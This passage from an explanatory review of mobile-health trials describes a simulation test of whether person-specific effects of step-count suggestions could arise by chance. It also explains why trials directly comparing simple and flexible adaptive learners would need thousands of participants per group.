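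To see what results chance alone could produce, the researchers fitted the learner's linear reward model to each person's data and then set the effect of suggestions to zero. When testing a context variable, they removed only that variable's influence on the effect. They kept the unexplained variation in steps and the recorded contexts, except for the dosage of recent suggestions. Then they reran the learner 500 times with new random draws.

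| Pattern in the forecasts | People showing it | Result in 500 simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions nearly always or almost never help | 18 of 63 | About 20% had more such people |
| Suggestions nearly always help | 17 of 63 | None had as many |
| Suggestions almost never help | 1 of 63 | All had more |
| Benefit depends on how much steps have varied | 39 of 60 | None had as many |
| Benefit depends on location | 7 of 12 | None had as many |
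| Benefit depends on app use | 4 of 43 | Typically more |

None of the 500 simulated trials produced as many as 17 people for whom suggestions nearly always seemed to help, which is strong evidence against chance as the explanation. The first row alone looks consistent with chance because the simulated learners often concluded wrongly that suggestions almost never help. The finding still needs some caution because Ghosh and colleagues separated the two directions to refine the combined result. Chance was also an unlikely explanation for the individual scores of 13 of the 18 people.

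Suggestions seemed to work better when a person's recent steps at that time of day had been relatively steady, and when they were at home or work. The team had also expected app use to matter, but the test showed no sign that it did. These results support including some context in the model. The finding about the 17 people doesn't support including context, because a learner with a single estimate per person could have detected it.

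The test assumes that the linear model is correct and that people's responses stay the same throughout. It also leaves out many of the 91 participants because their data were too sparse, especially for location. A learner can also find a real difference without making people much more active if the difference is small or found late.

### Comparing a flexible learner with a simple one

None of these trials randomized people between a flexible learner and a simple one. LowSalt4Life 2 can test whether adapting prompts is better than a fixed 80% chance of sending one, but everyone in its adaptive group had the same kind of learner. In ADAPT, Liu and colleagues plan to assign 150 patients to receive the ADAPT intervention or not, and separately to receive a second intervention, aimed at intrinsic motivation, or not. Only the ADAPT intervention uses a learner, so the trial cannot compare that learner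 with a simpler one.

A trial directly comparing simple and complex learners would need to be very large, because two learners that both work reasonably well are likely to differ less from each other than from random prompts. PEARL's team calculated that it needed 1,392 people per group to detect a difference of 200 steps a day. Halving the difference quadruples the number needed, so detecting 100 steps would take about 5,600 people per group, and 50 steps about 22,000. Only a company with very many users could easily run such a trial. Other teams have to compare the learners in simulations, where the result depends on the effects they assume prompts have.
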